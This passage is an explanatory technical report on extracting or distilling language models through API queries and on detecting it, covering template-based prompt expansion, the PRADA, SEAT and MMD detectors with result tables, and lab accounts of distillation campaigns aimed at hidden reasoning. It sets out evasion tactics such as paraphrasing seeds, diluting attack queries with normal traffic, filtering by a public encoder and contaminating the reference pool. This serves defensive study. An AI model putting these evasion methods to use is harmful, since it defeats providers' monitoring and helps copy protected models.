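An attacker can also write a template and change the words in its slots. For example, "Write a [language] function that [task], and explain each step" gives 2,000 prompts with 10 languages and 200 tasks. Or the attacker can show a second language model five genuine instructions, ask for a hundred similar ones, and then use those as the next examples. In a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described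 Chinese pipelines with several stages, including synthetic data generation. Such a pipeline could well expand seed prompts in this way, but the quoted passage doesn't describe the prompts.

Small changes to a seed are less useful against language models than against image classifiers. A slightly altered image can show where a classifier's label changes, but a reworded question about mortgages mostly brings back the same advice. An attacker who wants varied training data needs prompts that ask for different things, so templates and expansion are probably more useful than rewording. They also produce prompts that are further from their seeds and harder to link to them. Small changes are still useful against a text classifier, such as one that labels reviews as positive or negative, because it has decision boundaries to find.

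### Signals that carry over from images

Text has no equivalent of the step size λ. Changing "increase" to "decrease" reverses a sentence's meaning, while changing "big" to "large" hardly affects it, so one-word edits don't produce the regular distances that PRADA detects in images. Detectors that depend on a short list of classes, such as HODA and FDINet, also don't work when the deployed model writes free text, though they could still apply to text classifiers.

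Near-duplicates are a more promising signal if the provider compares meanings instead of words. "How can I pay off my mortgage early?" and "What's the quickest way to clear a home loan?" have almost no words in common, but a sentence encoder, the text counterpart of SEAT's image encoder, should place them close together. Queries built from a template have a regular structure as well as similar encodings. However, an honest company's software may also put every customer's request into the same template, so regularity alone doesn't prove an attack.

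*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested nearly original versions of PRADA and SEAT on text, and neither could tell attacks from normal traffic. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of normal streams and 49.0% of attack streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of normal accounts and 15.0% of attackers, although its false-alarm rate on images had been below 0.05%. The SEAT result is weak evidence about perturbed seeds, because most of the attacks in the test did not create families of similar queries.

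### A detector that tests whole windows of traffic

The same study, from June 2026, proposes a detector that compares a window of recent queries with past normal traffic. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), VarDetect's measure of the distance between two sets of codes. The window can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. The detector works as follows:

1. A ready-made sentence encoder encodes every query.
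2. The provider divides its past normal queries into a reference pool (80%) and a test pool (20%), which it uses only to measure false alarms.
3. The provider sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the squared MMD between pairs of batches from the reference pool.
4. For each new window of 1,500 queries, the detector averages the squared MMD over 20 reference batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

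The false-alarm rate was 5.3% with only one reference batch per window, so averaging over 20 batches seems to explain the lower rate of 0.3%.

The team tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic, drawn from four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Attack queries | Normal queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | medical questions generated by the attack | medical questions from real chatbot logs | 1 |
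| Model-Leeching | questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, inside a template | the original SQuAD questions | 1 |
| MeaeQ | task-relevant text from Wikipedia | posts labelled for hate speech, news, and two sets of film reviews | 4 |
| BERT-API | random words or natural text from Wikipedia | film reviews, sentence pairs, and two question collections | 8 |

For each pair, the team mixed attack queries into normal traffic in several proportions. The next table shows the percentage of windows each detector flagged, averaged over all fourteen pairs and three runs. It uses versions of PRADA and SEAT adapted to the same encoder and calibration. The Mahalanobis detector measures each query's distance from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for the traffic's spread, and averages these distances.

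| Detector | Normal windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

MMD had the best results except at the 5% share, where the Mahalanobis detector caught more attacks but also flagged one normal window in seven. With a looser threshold, MMD might have caught as many.

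The adapted PRADA gave erratic results. In one attack on a film-review classifier, it flagged 69% of windows in which 25% of the queries came from the attack, none at 50% and all at 100%. It raises an alarm when its score is unusually high or low, so as the attack share grew, the score may have left the normal range in one direction and then passed back through it to the other side.

SEAT also had to flag both too many and too few similar pairs of queries. When it flagged only too many, it caught 64.3% of pure attack windows, which matches nine of the fourteen pairings of normal and attack traffic. In the other five, the attack queries were probably more varied than the normal ones.

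### Why small shares are hard to detect

The detection rate falls steeply between a 10% and a 5% share because of how MMD responds to mixing. If a share ρ of the window comes from an attack and the rest is normal, then on average

MMD²(window, normal) = ρ² × MMD²(attack, normal)

Halving the share therefore cuts the signal to a quarter, while the random variation between batches stays about the same.

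The number of seeds should matter too. Suppose the kernel, MMD's measure of similarity between two queries, averages 0.2 for unrelated prompts and 0.9 for two variants of the same seed. If an attacker fills a window with variants of m seeds that otherwise look like ordinary prompts, the expected squared MMD is 0.7/m, or 0.07 for ten seeds and 0.0007 for a thousand. It is also 0.0007 for ten seeds if the variants make up only 10% of the window and the rest is normal queries. An attacker with few seeds should therefore be easier to catch, as with images, but can hide by adding normal queries or finding more seeds.

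At the 5% share, MMD caught an average of 82.5% of windows in the four BERT-API attacks that used random words, but only 18% in the four that used natural text. In two of the natural-text attacks, it caught just 4%. Perturbed seeds start as genuine prompts, so they may be closer to the natural-text attacks in how hard they are to detect.

### The closest test to a perturbed seed

Of the fourteen pairs, Model-Leeching most resembles a perturbed-seed attack, because it puts different questions into the same template. MMD detected it in every window, even when it made up only 5% of the traffic. SEAT also detected it in every window, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. This suggests that counting pairs of similar queries can work on text when the attacker uses a template.

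SEAT would find far fewer similar pairs if the attacker paraphrased several seeds instead of using one template. The adapted version treats two queries as similar if they are closer than 99% of normal pairs, so a normal window of 1,500 queries contains about 11,000 similar pairs by chance. An attacker who sends 5% of the window contributes 75 queries. These form up to 2,775 similar pairs among themselves if they all share a template, but only about 245 if they are paraphrases of ten unrelated seeds, which would be hard to notice without a stricter definition of similarity.

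The perfect score on Model-Leeching also calls for caution because the normal traffic consisted of plain SQuAD questions without a template, so the detector may have recognised only the template's wording. A service whose honest customers also use templates would be a harder test. The questions inserted into the template came from a large existing collection, whereas a perturbed-seed attacker would have to make most of them from a few examples.

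### The adaptive test

The study's adaptive attacker used two variants of MeaeQ to attack a film-review classifier. MeaeQ selects existing text from Wikipedia rather than perturbing seeds. One variant penalised selections that would increase the MMD, and the other preferred text close to the region the detector accepts as normal.

| Attack | Windows caught, 5% share | Windows caught, 10% share or more | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the deployed model |
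|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84 | 100 | 76.38 | 78.33 |
| With an MMD penalty | 70 | 100 | 67.43 | 70.07 |
| Close to the accepted region | 78 | 100 | 67.09 | 70.87 |

Both variants lowered the copy's score by about nine points. Guessing would score about 50% on this task, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the original attack's gain over guessing.

The fall in detection is less certain. Each rate comes from 50 windows, so the drop from 84% to 70% is only seven windows. In the main experiment, the same unmodified attack had an average detection rate of 94.7% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is what three runs of 84%, 100% and 100% would give. If those were the results, chance alone changed the detection rate by 16 points, more than either adaptive variant did.

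Even a 70% detection rate would be a serious obstacle to a long attack. At a 5% share, each window carries 75 useful queries, so an attacker who wants 750 needs ten windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of passing all ten undetected would be about six in a million.

This study does not test attacks that expand a few genuine prompts by paraphrasing them or using another model, and the team lists paraphrasing and style transfer among the stronger evasions it left untested. A paraphrasing attacker could generate many versions of each seed, encode them with a public sentence encoder and send only those that look most like normal traffic. The adaptive results suggest that this would reduce quality somewhat, but the reduction could be smaller than for MeaeQ because the attacker can change a prompt's style while keeping its content.

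### Attack queries in the reference pool

Attack queries in the reference pool can hide an attack as well as cause false alarms. The team added different amounts of these queries to the pool and recalibrated the threshold each time. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged.

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Normal windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
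| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 100 |

The detector could barely detect the attack when attack queries made up the same share of the window as of the pool, because the two mixtures then looked the same. An attacker who had been sending queries at a steady rate since before the provider set up the detector could therefore go unnoticed, while honest traffic set off most of the alarms. When attack queries made up 10% of the pool, the detector flagged 62.6% of windows with a 5% attack share, presumably because those windows contained too few attack queries to match the pool.

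### What the laboratories say about repeated prompts

Real campaigns use variations of the same prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. The company says such a prompt may seem harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. It lists "highly repetitive structures" and a large volume of requests in a few areas among the hallmarks of distillation. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting systems to find these patterns, but it doesn't explain how they match variations of a prompt or report their error rates.

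OpenAI has also described finding a campaign through its prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the campaign targeted the models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company observed 16,000 requests with a particular extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. Further investigation found related prompt patterns across more than 15,000 users. Users in the first group sent an average of fewer than four such requests, far too few for any of the account-level detectors tested on images.

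Unlike perturbed images, prompts of this kind have to ask for the reasoning in some form, so a classifier can look for that request in a single prompt. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to check individual requests for extraction attempts and separately looks for coordinated campaigns, using signals from both requests and accounts. But Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that people also use the common methods of eliciting reasoning for benign purposes, which makes detection difficult.

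These statements give no detection or false-alarm rates for repeated prompts, so they can't replace the missing test of perturbed seeds. But they do show how small an attack's share of traffic can be. If a service handled 10 million requests in two days, 16,000 attack requests would make up 0.16% of them. The average MMD signal across all that traffic would be about a thousandth of its strength at a 5% share. To use a window test against such an attack, a provider would first have to narrow the traffic, for example to accounts that share payment details or to prompts with similar wording.
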